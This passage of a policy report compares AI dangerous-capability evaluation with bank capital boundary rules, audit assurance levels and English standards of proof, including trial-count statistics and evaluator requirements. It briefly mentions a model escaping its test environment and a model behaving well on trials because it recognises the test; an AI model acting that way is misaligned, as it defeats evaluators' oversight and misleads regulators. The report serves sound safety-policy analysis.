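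*The prudential regime for trading activities* (2010), by the Financial Services Authority, then the UK regulator, examined $240 billion of losses at ten investment banks. Johnson cites its finding that credit accounted for over 85% of the trading-book losses. Poor models explain much of that, and the figure doesn't show how many assets banks had placed in the trading book to lower their capital requirements. Still, the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) concluded that a bank's intent was hard to police. Relying on intent when similar risks had very different capital requirements had left the rules open to arbitrage, in which banks choose a category for its lower requirement.

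### The accounting change of October 2008

The best-measured moves were between accounting categories, which are separate from the two books. An asset's book determines how much capital the bank needs, while its accounting category affects how much capital the bank has, because a recorded loss reduces capital. Under IAS 39, the international accounting standard for financial assets at the time, banks recorded some assets at fair value, roughly the current market price, and others at amortised cost, which ignores a fall in price unless the bank has reason to doubt that it will be repaid.

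On 13 October 2008, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) allowed banks to move many assets out of the fair-value categories. Its *Reclassification of Financial Assets (Amendments to IAS 39 and IFRS 7)* (2008) gives the deterioration of world markets as an example of the "rare circumstances" that justified a move. It also notes that EU finance ministers did not want accounting rules to put European banks at a disadvantage, since US rules already permitted such moves.

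Banks could also backdate these moves. According to IAS Plus' *Revised IAS 39 reclassification amendments* (2008), a move made before 1 November could take effect from as early as 1 July. If a bond was worth €100 on 1 July and €80 at the end of October, a bank that left it at fair value would record a loss of €20. A bank that had seen the price fall could instead move the bond in October, backdate the move to 1 July, and keep the bond at €100.

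### Who moved assets, and what they gained

Fiechter's *Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39* (2011) examined the 2008 accounts of 219 European banks. About a third had made extensive use of the option to move assets between categories, and the average amount moved was 3.9% of total assets. The moves raised these banks' average return on equity from -1.4% to 1.3%. Large institutions seem to have used the option more. European securities regulators found that 61 of 100 large EU financial companies had used it (IAS Plus, *CESR's report on reclassification of financial instruments*, 2009).

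Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2023) tried to establish the motive in a larger study, *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, which followed 302 listed banks in 39 countries. In 2008, 124 of them moved assets and 82 gained regulatory capital by doing so, about €19.1 billion in total. Governments put €107.8 billion into the same group of banks, so moving assets was a minor source of capital overall. The median gain was 0.09% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (assets counted in proportion to their risk), although a few banks gained more than 1%.

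Banks with an above-average cushion of capital over the legal minimum were about 19 percentage points less likely than other banks to use the option to move assets. This doesn't prove that weaker banks moved assets to save capital, because they may also have wanted to report better profits. Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske therefore compared banks under different national rules. Some regulators already excluded unrealised losses on "available for sale" assets when they calculated a bank's capital. In those countries, moving such assets saved little or no capital, but banks still had the other reasons to move them. Among banks that used the option, those subject to the exclusion were 17 percentage points less likely to move assets of this class, or 26 points when the comparison covered only banks that had gained capital. The first estimate is only weakly significant, but both suggest that banks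 are less likely to move assets when doing so saves them less capital.

Banks almost stopped moving assets between categories when they could no longer backdate the moves. In 2009, only eight banks gained capital this way, about €0.5 billion in total. Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske attribute the earlier popularity of the moves to hindsight, but asset prices also recovered during 2009, so banks had fewer losses to avoid.

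When a bank announced that it had moved assets, its shares fell by about 1% relative to the market, though the estimate is imprecise. Banks that moved assets also had weaker credit ratings and slower share-price recoveries in later years, especially if they had received no government money. These banks were probably weaker to begin with, so the moves may not have caused the later problems.

These figures show that many institutions will relabel assets when they can do so openly and stand to gain. They do not show how many would break a rule to do it, because the IASB had invited the moves. They also do not provide the missing share in the break-even calculation for AI, which is a share of decisions, whereas 27% is the share of banks that gained capital.

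### The Basel Committee's boundary rules

After the crisis, the Basel Committee revised the rules that separate the two books. The current text, *Boundary between the banking book and the trading book*, still starts with the bank's purpose in holding an asset. An asset belongs in the trading book if the bank holds it for short-term resale, to profit from short-term price movements, to lock in arbitrage profits, or to hedge such positions. But the bank must assign the asset to a book when first recording it, and three lists limit the bank's choice.

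Some assets must go in the trading book, such as those that would leave the bank with a net bet against a company's shares. Others must go in the banking book, including unlisted shares, property, and loans to households and small firms. Regulators presume that a third group is held for trading, such as listed shares and anything acquired through market-making (standing ready to buy and sell for customers). A bank that wants to put one of these in the banking book bears the burden of proof. It must give its supervisor evidence that it doesn't hold the asset for trading, and get explicit approval. Without approval, the asset goes in the trading book.

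Supervisors may allow a later switch only in extraordinary circumstances, such as the permanent closure of a trading desk. Neither a fall in the market nor a change of intent alone is a valid reason. Senior managers and the supervisor must both approve the switch in advance, and the bank must disclose it publicly. The switch is normally irrevocable. Selling the asset from one book to the other at a market price also counts as a switch.

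If the supervisor approves the switch, the bank calculates its total capital requirement immediately before and after it. If the requirement falls, the bank must add the difference back as a surcharge. In the example above, moving the government bonds to the banking book would cut the requirement from €6 million to zero, so the bank would face a €6 million surcharge and its total requirement would stay the same. The surcharge shrinks as the bonds mature. If a switch increases the requirement, the bank must meet the higher one.

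The text also covers banks that leave an asset where it is and transfer only its risk, through an internal contract between departments. Transferring risk from the trading book to the banking book has no effect on required capital. A transfer in the other direction affects required capital only if it meets certain conditions. For credit risk, these include a matching contract with an outside party.

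The surcharge would not have cancelled the gains of 2008. It depends on how a switch changes the capital a bank needs, whereas the IAS 39 option increased the capital banks had by letting them avoid recording a loss. The other boundary rules would have blocked part of those gains. Banks must value trading-book assets at fair value every day, so a bank could stop only by moving an asset out of the trading book, and falling prices would not justify the move. For assets already in the banking book, only an exclusion like the one some national regulators applied would have removed the gain.

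### Why regulators did not choose one charge

Bank regulators considered uniformity. In 2010 the Financial Services Authority set out an option called "uniform capital standards", which would make the boundary irrelevant, and described it as one of two options close to its own thinking. Johnson also lists removing the boundary as a possible reform, but notes that the two kinds of business may justify different capital rules. The Basel Committee kept the boundary, partly because the revised version fitted how banks managed their risks.

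Even the uniform option did not require the same capital for every risk. It would have required the same capital for a given bond in either book, while still using different methods for default, share-price and currency risk. The AI equivalent is a rule that the same finding be judged the same way whatever its label. Such a rule could still require stricter proof for biological weapons than for manipulation.

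The Basel Committee moved partway towards uniformity. Its 2013 proposals limited switching between the trading and banking books and sought to bring their capital charges closer together, especially for default risk. The Committee expected banks to have less incentive to move assets as the charges converged. AI regulators could similarly bring standards of proof closer together for domains that overlap, such as cyber offence and loss of control, while leaving those for biology and manipulation far apart.

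### Slow enforcement

The international text has an effective date of 1 January 2023, but it binds banks only where governments put it into law and supervisors enforce it. The EU has put the boundary rules into law but repeatedly delayed applying them. In August 2026 the EU's banking regulator advised national supervisors not to prioritise enforcing the rules until the end of 2029, or until new legislation settles the matter if that comes sooner (EBA, *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on the application of the provisions*, 2026). The advice takes effect only if a measure the Commission adopted in June enters into force, and in August the European Parliament and the Council were still examining that measure.

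Competition is the main reason for the delay. The Commission did not want European banks to face stricter rules than their rivals. Other jurisdictions have fallen behind or diverged, most notably the United States, according to the consultancy iason (2026). The EBA adds that without the delay, banks would have to run two versions of the boundary at once. It also wants to keep suspending the reports in which banks would list their switches between books.

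There is therefore almost no evidence from the EU on how well the full set of rules works. The best evidence that removing the gain from relabelling discourages it still comes from the national exclusions of 2008, which covered only one class of assets.

### An equivalent for AI

Three rules would apply the same method to AI models:

- **A fixed list of domains, with presumptions.** The EU's Code already fixes four risks. A regulator could add a list of findings that presumptively belong to each, so that a model's escape from its test environment would count as loss of control unless the developer persuaded the regulator otherwise.
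- **The stricter standard for overlaps.** A capability that fits two domains would have to meet the more demanding standard of the two.
- **No relief from a change of label.** If a developer moved a finding, redrew a domain or dropped one, the old requirement would continue to apply until new evidence about the capability itself justified a lighter one.

Suppose a regulator restricts models at a 2% probability of danger for loss of control and at 10% for cyber offence, and a finding puts one model's probability at 5%. The regulator restricts the model if the finding is filed under loss of control, but not if the developer refiles it under cyber offence. Under the third rule, the 2% cut-off still applies after the refiling, so the model is still restricted.

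The rules would not have to work perfectly. In the earlier example with one biology decision and one manipulation decision, suppose developers tried to relabel 30% of biology cases. If the rules stopped 70% of those attempts, 9% of all biology cases would still be relabeled, just below the break-even share of about 10%.

The third rule would also have required OpenAI to keep its 2023 limit on persuasive models until it produced evidence for relaxing it. But that limit used an undefined term, so the rule would have preserved that flaw. Regulators would need a way to approve genuine corrections, as bank supervisors can approve moving assets between categories when a trading desk closes.

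### Where the comparison is weak

Financial assets are easier to identify than AI capabilities. A bond has an issuer, a maturity date and usually a price, and anyone can check whether a share is listed. A capability can be observed only through tests, most of which the developer designs, and two teams may describe the same behaviour as skilled hacking or as disobedience. The banking surcharge applies only after an asset has a category, but an AI developer makes the important choice earlier, when it decides what a new finding is evidence of. Presumptions about categories would therefore matter more for AI than the ban on relief, and they would be harder to write.

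Another difference is that the surcharge on a bond lasts until the bond matures, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. Unless the old requirement passed to the model's successors, the developer could choose the label again with each release.

Bank capital requirements are amounts of money, so they are easy to compare before and after an asset changes category. Standards of proof for AI have no common unit. If biology required trials with novices and cyber required attacks on a simulated network, neither test would be stricter in any simple sense, so a finding that fitted both domains would have to pass both. That would be workable for a few findings but burdensome if most findings fitted both domains.

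A bank supervisor must approve each move between categories in advance, at least formally. The EU's AI Office normally receives a Model Report after the developer has sorted its findings, and can't object if it doesn't know that a finding was moved. The suspended EU reports show that bank supervisors can also lack information about moves. Requiring developers to keep a record of findings would help, but they could still leave a finding out.

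Relabelling may not be the easiest way to avoid a requirement. The Financial Services Authority describes how six large institutions valued similar complex securities at the end of 2007. The highest and lowest valuations differed by more than the most capital that any of the institutions would have had to hold against the securities, so a bank could in principle have covered its requirement by choosing a higher valuation, without changing the securities' category. Neither a ban on relief from relabelling nor a uniform confidence level would have limited that choice. AI developers have similar freedom in scoring tests, for example when they decide how to count refusals.

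## External evaluators: what can be held constant across domains

External evaluators are one limit on a developer's freedom in scoring its own tests. Supporters of a single standard expect evaluators to be more consistent if they can apply that standard to every risk. Whether they would be depends on how much of their work can stay the same when the subject changes from viruses to computer networks or political persuasion.

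### What the Code requires of evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models for every systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3.5, Future of Life Institute edition). Evaluators qualify if they have significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without express permission. Otherwise they could learn the tests and prepare their next models for them.

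There are two exemptions. One covers models that are similar to an older, safe model. The other covers a signatory that looked for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any, provided it searched early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The signatory may then rely on its own tests, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The appendix does not specify how much weight to give that uncertainty.

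The second exemption could produce unequal evidence across risks even when companies follow every rule. If many outside firms can test for cyber offence but few can test for manipulation, a signatory might have outside results for the first risk and none for the second.

Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluators, internal or external, must receive:

- access to the model, including where appropriate its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
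- information such as the model's specifications, relevant training data and earlier test results;
- time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, for which at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases;
- computing power, staff and engineering support, partly so that they can spot refusals and software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is.

The appendix also gives indicative qualifications for team members: a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published test of their own design, or three years' work in the field. These duties are the same for all four risks, but most depend on what is "appropriate" for the risk or the test.

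### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office plans to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the workshop on 21 October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have domain expertise and the skills to assess systemic risk, and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence, and the Office warns that its views may change. The scheme concerns evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded from the workshop the independent experts whom the Commission may itself appoint to test models.

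Independence can mean the same thing in every domain, because a financial tie to the developer is as troubling in a cyber test as in a biological one. Qualification, however, depends on the domain. An evaluator might deserve 9 out of 10 for cyber and 3 for biology, and an average of 6 would mislead anyone who relied on it for either.

The Office also buys expertise by domain. SecureBio (2026) announced that it belongs to a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that won the contract to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SecureBio also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, so one small non-profit has worked for both a developer and the regulator. This did not necessarily bias either job, but it shows how few qualified evaluators there are. A strict rule on independence could leave some domains with almost none.

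A good score would not show how strong a particular result is, because a well-qualified, independent team can still run too few trials or report them in a way that can't be compared with another team's.

### Biology results that nobody can compare

Evaluations are hard to compare even within a single domain. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. For example, Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4 produced a ratio of 2.53 and Astra scored 55.8% on one of OpenAI's tests, but an official can't tell from these numbers which model is more dangerous.

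A uniform confidence level would not help, because 95% confidence in a ratio and 95% confidence in a test score are claims about different things. GovAI instead recommends that developers use a standardised format to report the help a model gives, and tie each capability threshold to a named response. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

A detailed reporting standard for biology already exists. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks whether a developer's report gives enough detail for outsiders to judge each test, under six headings:

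- **Threat relevance:** the danger that the test concerns, a sample question with the model's response, and any results that would rule the capability in or out.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, how the testers created the grading criteria, and how they checked the grading, whether people or a model did it.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time, and the methods used to draw out its ability.
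- **Model performance:** average or best scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people performed and who they were, or why a human comparison would not make sense and what replaced it.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, whether the developer registered that in advance, expected performance in the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements.

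STREAM began with chemistry and biology because security agencies had long studied the misuse of chemical and biological agents, and because there seemed to be more agreement on capability thresholds there than for many other risks. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, they suggest that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement.

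The items under threat relevance and interpretation would fill the main gap in OpenAI's August statement about Astra, in which OpenAI did not specify what result would have cleared the model. They would also have helped with persuasion, where OpenAI never specified how effective a "country-wide change agent" was. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* likewise applies the same sequence of stages (design, implementation, execution and documentation) to trials with people and automated tests.

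However, STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could answer every item and still have run a poor test or drawn a rash conclusion from a good one.

### How many failures rule out a capability

Statistics seem to offer something firmer that evaluators could hold constant. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An evaluator who sees only failures can exclude a success rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence once this chance is no greater than 5%:

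(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a success rate of 5% this gives 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59 straight failures. For 1% it takes 299.

The rough cost of reaching these numbers in cyber is now known. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests on it with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

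| Success rate excluded | Straight failures needed, 95% confidence | Cost at $168 a run | Straight failures needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about $10,000 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | about $50,000 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about $500,000 | 4,603 |

GPT-6.2 Astra never failed, so the prices apply to a hypothetical weaker model that costs the same to run. Failed runs may cost more, because a model that finds no way in can keep trying until its budget runs out. Time is less of an obstacle, because the test took five hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*) and an evaluator with enough computers can run many attempts at once.

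Evaluators normally run far fewer attempts than this. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve straight failures would rule out only success rates above about 22%. On an earlier and easier network, AISI gave some models an average of five runs at the largest computing budget. Claude Mythos Preview solved that network in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with that success rate would fail five times in a row about 17% of the time.

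### What 95% confidence leaves open

Excluding a 5% success rate at 95% confidence means that a model with that success rate would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that a model is safe also depends on how likely the danger seemed before the test, so passing does not mean that the model is 95% likely to be safe.

Suppose a dangerous model succeeds on 5% of attempts and a safe one never does. If the evaluator initially put the chance of danger at 20%, 59 straight failures reduce it to about 1.2%. If the evaluator started at 50%, they reduce it to 4.6%. Under the illustrative cut-offs from the start of the report, the evaluator would clear the model in either case for manipulation (33%) but not for biological weapons (1%). Using the same confidence level for every test would therefore not produce equal certainty about danger, even if every test were perfect.

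Kaur's figure of 915 prompts for a 1% rate is higher than 299 because Kaur demands stronger evidence and assumes that even an acceptable model sometimes misbehaves.

The success rate an evaluator needs to rule out also depends on how much an attacker loses by failing. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe a non-state attacker with a budget of up to €1 million. At $168 a run, $1 million would buy almost 6,000 attempts, so a model that succeeded once in a thousand would be expected to succeed about six times. An evaluator who had ruled out only success rates of 1% or more would have missed this risk. Real attackers can't retry quite so freely, because defenders may notice them. But someone who fails at a laboratory procedure may lose weeks of work and scarce materials, so ruling out a 1% rate is more reassuring in a laboratory than on a network.

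In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi worked out the statistics of such negative claims more generally. Applying their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the negative findings that their policy claims implied. They also derived a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after each trial and stops when it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. It can't reduce the 59 straight failures needed to exclude a 5% rate, because that number is already the minimum, but it helps with larger tests that allow a safe model an occasional success.

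Their paper also covers tests of several capabilities at once, which is relevant to the case for one standard. An evaluator who tests four domains at 95% confidence may wrongly clear at least one of them about 19% of the time, if the model is dangerous in all four and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction keeps the total below 5% by allowing each test an error of only 1.25%, which raises the number of failures needed to rule out a 1% success rate from 299 to 437. The evaluator could keep the same total but set a stricter test for biology, where a mistake would do the most harm. Allowing an error of 0.5% in biology and 1.5% in each of the other three domains would take 528 failures in biology and 418 in each of the others.

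### The price of a laboratory trial

Testing directly whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory requires human participants, who are slower and more expensive than copies of a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless stand-in virus. All participants had the internet, and half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

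Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to show much about the difference, because Hong and colleagues had chosen the number of participants expecting success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results favoured AI. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

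Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, nine times the cost of 299 cyber runs, excluding the laboratory, staff and materials. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 350 people in each group, and their pay for the same hours at the same wage would be about $2.1 million.

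The sessions alone took almost twice the 20 business days that the Code considers adequate for most tests. Publication came six months after the last session, and by then developers had released stronger models. A developer that had to repeat the trial for every release could never keep up with its own releases, so it will rely on quicker tests of knowledge and occasionally run a trial like this one to check whether those tests predict anything.

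The zero-success formula doesn't fit the trial anyway, because some people complete the tasks without AI. An evaluator has to measure how much AI raises the success rate, and ruling out a small increase over a baseline takes many more observations than ruling out success altogether.

### Equal statistics, unequal evidence

Even if a regulator could cover the cost and obtained 299 straight failures in both cyber and biology, one result could be much stronger evidence than the other.

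The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated runs on one simulated network are not fully independent, because a single unusual defence or faulty tool could make them all fail. Survey statisticians correct for this similarity by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members are. With 300 runs spread over ten networks, 30 on each, and an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8. The runs would then count as about 44 independent ones, too few to rule out even a 5% success rate. The same problem arises in biology when all the participants share one laboratory and one set of instructions.

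A model's failures are also weaker evidence of inability if the testers did not draw out its full ability. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (units of text that models process). Poor use of AI is partly realistic, since the worry is about novices. But Hong and colleagues warn that more skilled users might have achieved more and that their results don't show the worst case. In a cyber test, by contrast, the evaluator controls the tools and prompts and can keep improving them. AISI adds that confidence in an argument from inability should fall as a model's results approach the threshold, because drawing out slightly more of the model's ability could then put it over.

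The hardest of these differences to correct is how well the task represents the threat, because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, only an assumption connects a test score to the real task. Cyber tests come fairly close to real attacks, although AISI notes that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. This makes them easier than well-defended targets, so failing them is better evidence of safety than passing them is of danger. The hardest tests are more realistic, but there are fewer of them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware. It failed all seven of the hardest, but even seven independent failures would rule out only success rates above about 35%.

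In biology, the substitutes are further from the threat. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. The laboratory trial came closer, but participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the steps into one continuous process.

The formula fits manipulation worst. Almost every model changes some opinions, so there is no run of failures to count, and an evaluator has to decide how large a change is dangerous. For loss of control, a model might behave well on all 299 trials because it recognises the test, in which case more trials would add almost no evidence.

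### Stating how much assurance an audit gives

Financial auditors handle differences in the strength of their evidence by stating how much assurance they give. In a full audit they give "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, and state whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. In a review, which involves less work, they give "limited assurance" and state only whether they noticed anything wrong. US listed companies, for example, have their annual accounts audited and their quarterly accounts reviewed. Readers know what each term means, so they don't expect both documents to be equally reliable.

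*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy at OpenAI who founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent safety audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
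|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
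| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to become achievable that year, but thought levels 3 and 4 needed more research. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They prescribed little else, because the right level depends on how much the audit costs and how much harm an error would do. Higher levels may suit risks that worry people more, or cases where a company has strong reasons to cut corners. These considerations also support a graded standard.

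Declaring the level of assurance for each risk would give supporters of a single standard much of the consistency they want, without requiring every risk to meet the same level. Evaluators could learn one set of definitions and use it in every domain, and readers could see that a company had obtained moderate assurance on cyber but only limited assurance on manipulation.

The proposed levels, however, depend mainly on how long the auditor stays, how much the auditor may see and whether the company could deceive the auditor, so they measure only part of the strength of the evidence. A level 2 audit of manipulation would involve the same access as a level 2 audit of cyber, but the auditor would have no test of whether a model can swing an election. For each domain, the declaration would also need to include the success rate or effect that the tests rule out, the confidence level, and how far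 the test tasks differ from the real threat. In cyber the extra trials would be affordable, since 299 runs at $168 each cost about a sixth of the cheapest level 1 audit.

The AI Office could test whether evaluators would apply the levels consistently by giving several of them the same evidence and comparing the levels they declare. If they disagreed as much within biology as between biology and cyber, the definitions would be at fault, and requiring the same level in every domain would not fix them.

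If developers only have to declare which level of assurance they obtained, they can also choose the cheapest level for their most dangerous risk. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Even an independent auditor can only report the assurance obtained, so a regulator would still have to set a minimum for each risk. It could accept level 1 for manipulation and require level 2 for biological weapons, while defining the levels the same way for both.

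## The single civil standard of proof in English courts

England's highest court considered and rejected the idea of demanding stronger proof for some civil allegations than for others. A regulator would be adopting a similar idea if it demanded stronger proof for biological weapons than for manipulation. In an English criminal trial, the jury must be sure of guilt. Civil courts use the balance of probabilities, which means they accept a disputed fact if it is more likely than not to be true. The civil standard is the same for an unpaid bill and for an allegation of child abuse.

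In *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, Leggatt (2023), a UK Supreme Court judge, explained why the civil standard sets the threshold at a probability of one half. If a claimant's account of a debt is true, the claimant has a right to the money, and if it is false, the defendant has a right to keep it. A mistake in either direction is equally unjust, so the law divides the risk of error evenly. The cost-ratio formula gives the same threshold. A dispute about money therefore cannot test whether the standard should rise with the stakes. Child protection is a better test, because a mistake may leave a child with an abuser or break up an innocent family.

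### In re H and the "enhanced" standard

The House of Lords decided *In re H. and Others (Minors)* in 1996. A teenage girl said that her mother's partner had sexually abused her since she was seven or eight. A jury acquitted him of rape, but Nottinghamshire County Council still asked a family court to put her three younger sisters into care, relying only on her allegations. Under the Children Act 1989, a court can make a care order only if a child is suffering, or is "likely to suffer", significant harm. The trial judge distrusted the man's evidence and thought there was a real possibility that the girl was telling the truth. But he was not sure of it "to the requisite high standard of proof", so he refused the orders, and the Lords upheld the refusal by three to two.

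Lord Nicholls, in the majority, held that the ordinary balance of probabilities applied. He considered a third standard, between the civil and the criminal, that would rise with the gravity of the allegation and its consequences. He saw its appeal but thought it would add little and risk "confusion and uncertainty".

His account of the existing standard caused confusion anyway. He wrote that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true, and that a court therefore needs stronger evidence before it can find the allegation more likely than not. He insisted that the standard did not rise, but conceded that the result was "much the same" as if it had. Lord Lloyd, who dissented, warned that references to more convincing evidence could become a formula that people would misunderstand.

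Maclean and Hall (2008) were from Cafcass, the public body that looks after children's interests in family courts. They wrote that since 1996 it had been generally accepted that serious allegations faced an "enhanced standard of proof". In a ministerial answer (Hansard, 2003), the minister stated both that *In re H* required a higher standard of evidence for serious allegations and that the civil standard was unaffected.

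Lord Lloyd also objected that a standard of proof that rose with the seriousness of the harm would make it hardest to protect the children at greatest risk, because the council had to prove the danger. He called this a "bizarre result". The same could happen with AI if a regulator had to prove that a model is dangerous, since requiring more proof for more serious risks would then protect the developer. The same rule would protect the public if the developer had to prove that its model is safe.

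### Why the evidence varies when the standard does not

Lord Nicholls's distinction is sound, and Bayes' rule shows why. The rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

One allegation might have a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and another a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A witness statement with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the first to 71% and the second to 9%, so only the first would be proved on the balance of probabilities.

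| Probability the court requires | Likelihood ratio needed, 20% prior | Likelihood ratio needed, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | over 4 | over 99 |
| 75% | 12 | 297 |
| 95% | 76 | 1,881 |

English civil courts apply the 50% standard in the top row to both allegations, but they need evidence about 25 times as strong for the less likely one. Raising the standard for the first allegation from 50% to 95% would require evidence only 19 times as strong, so it is understandable that lawyers mistakenly thought improbable allegations had to meet a higher standard.

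However, the prior probability has to come from the circumstances, and a label such as "serious" is a poor guide to it. Baroness Hale later gave the example of an animal seen in Regent's Park in London. A lion would be equally dangerous wherever it was seen, but an animal on the grass where people walk their dogs is almost certainly a dog, while one beside an open lion enclosure at the zoo may well be a lion.

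AI evaluators could make the mistake she was correcting by assuming that catastrophic capabilities are improbable because they are catastrophic. They would then discount evidence of the worst dangers. They should instead base the prior probability on factors such as the model's general ability and how similar models performed.

### In re B: one standard, "neither more nor less"

The House of Lords returned to the question in *In re B (Children)* (2008). A girl had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse, and the court had to decide whether two younger children were at risk. After a 30-day hearing, the trial judge could neither find the abuse more likely than not nor rule it out, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Important House of Lords Case on Standard of Proof in Care Proceedings* (2008). The appellants wanted the Lords to lower the standard so that a real possibility of past abuse could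 support a finding of future risk, but all five judges refused.

Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the law treats facts as binary. When a party must prove a fact, the court has to decide whether it happened or not, and cannot find that it might have happened. If the court remains in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses. He declared "once and for all" that there is only one civil standard.

In a passage reproduced on a blog by Stop Injustice Now (2008), he traced the confusion to three kinds of case. In some, courts had called the proceedings civil but wanted something like the criminal standard because the consequences were serious, as when the government removed an immigrant for alleged deception. In others, judges had merely observed that it takes strong evidence to prove an improbable event. In the rest, judges had confused these two ideas.

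Baroness Hale held that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of the consequences should change the standard. She saw "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability," because some serious conduct, such as murder, is rare and some, such as drug abuse, is common. She also pointed out that the consequences are serious either way, since a mistake can separate a child from a good parent or leave the child with a dangerous one.

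She also wanted to protect families from the state. If a court could act because it could not rule out abuse, the accused parent would in effect have to prove that the abuse never happened. Developers who restrict a model because they "cannot rule out" a capability use the same reasoning that she rejected for parents.

Her argument about consequences supports a cut-off near one half only because the two errors are roughly equally bad, which is not the case in the illustrative biology example.

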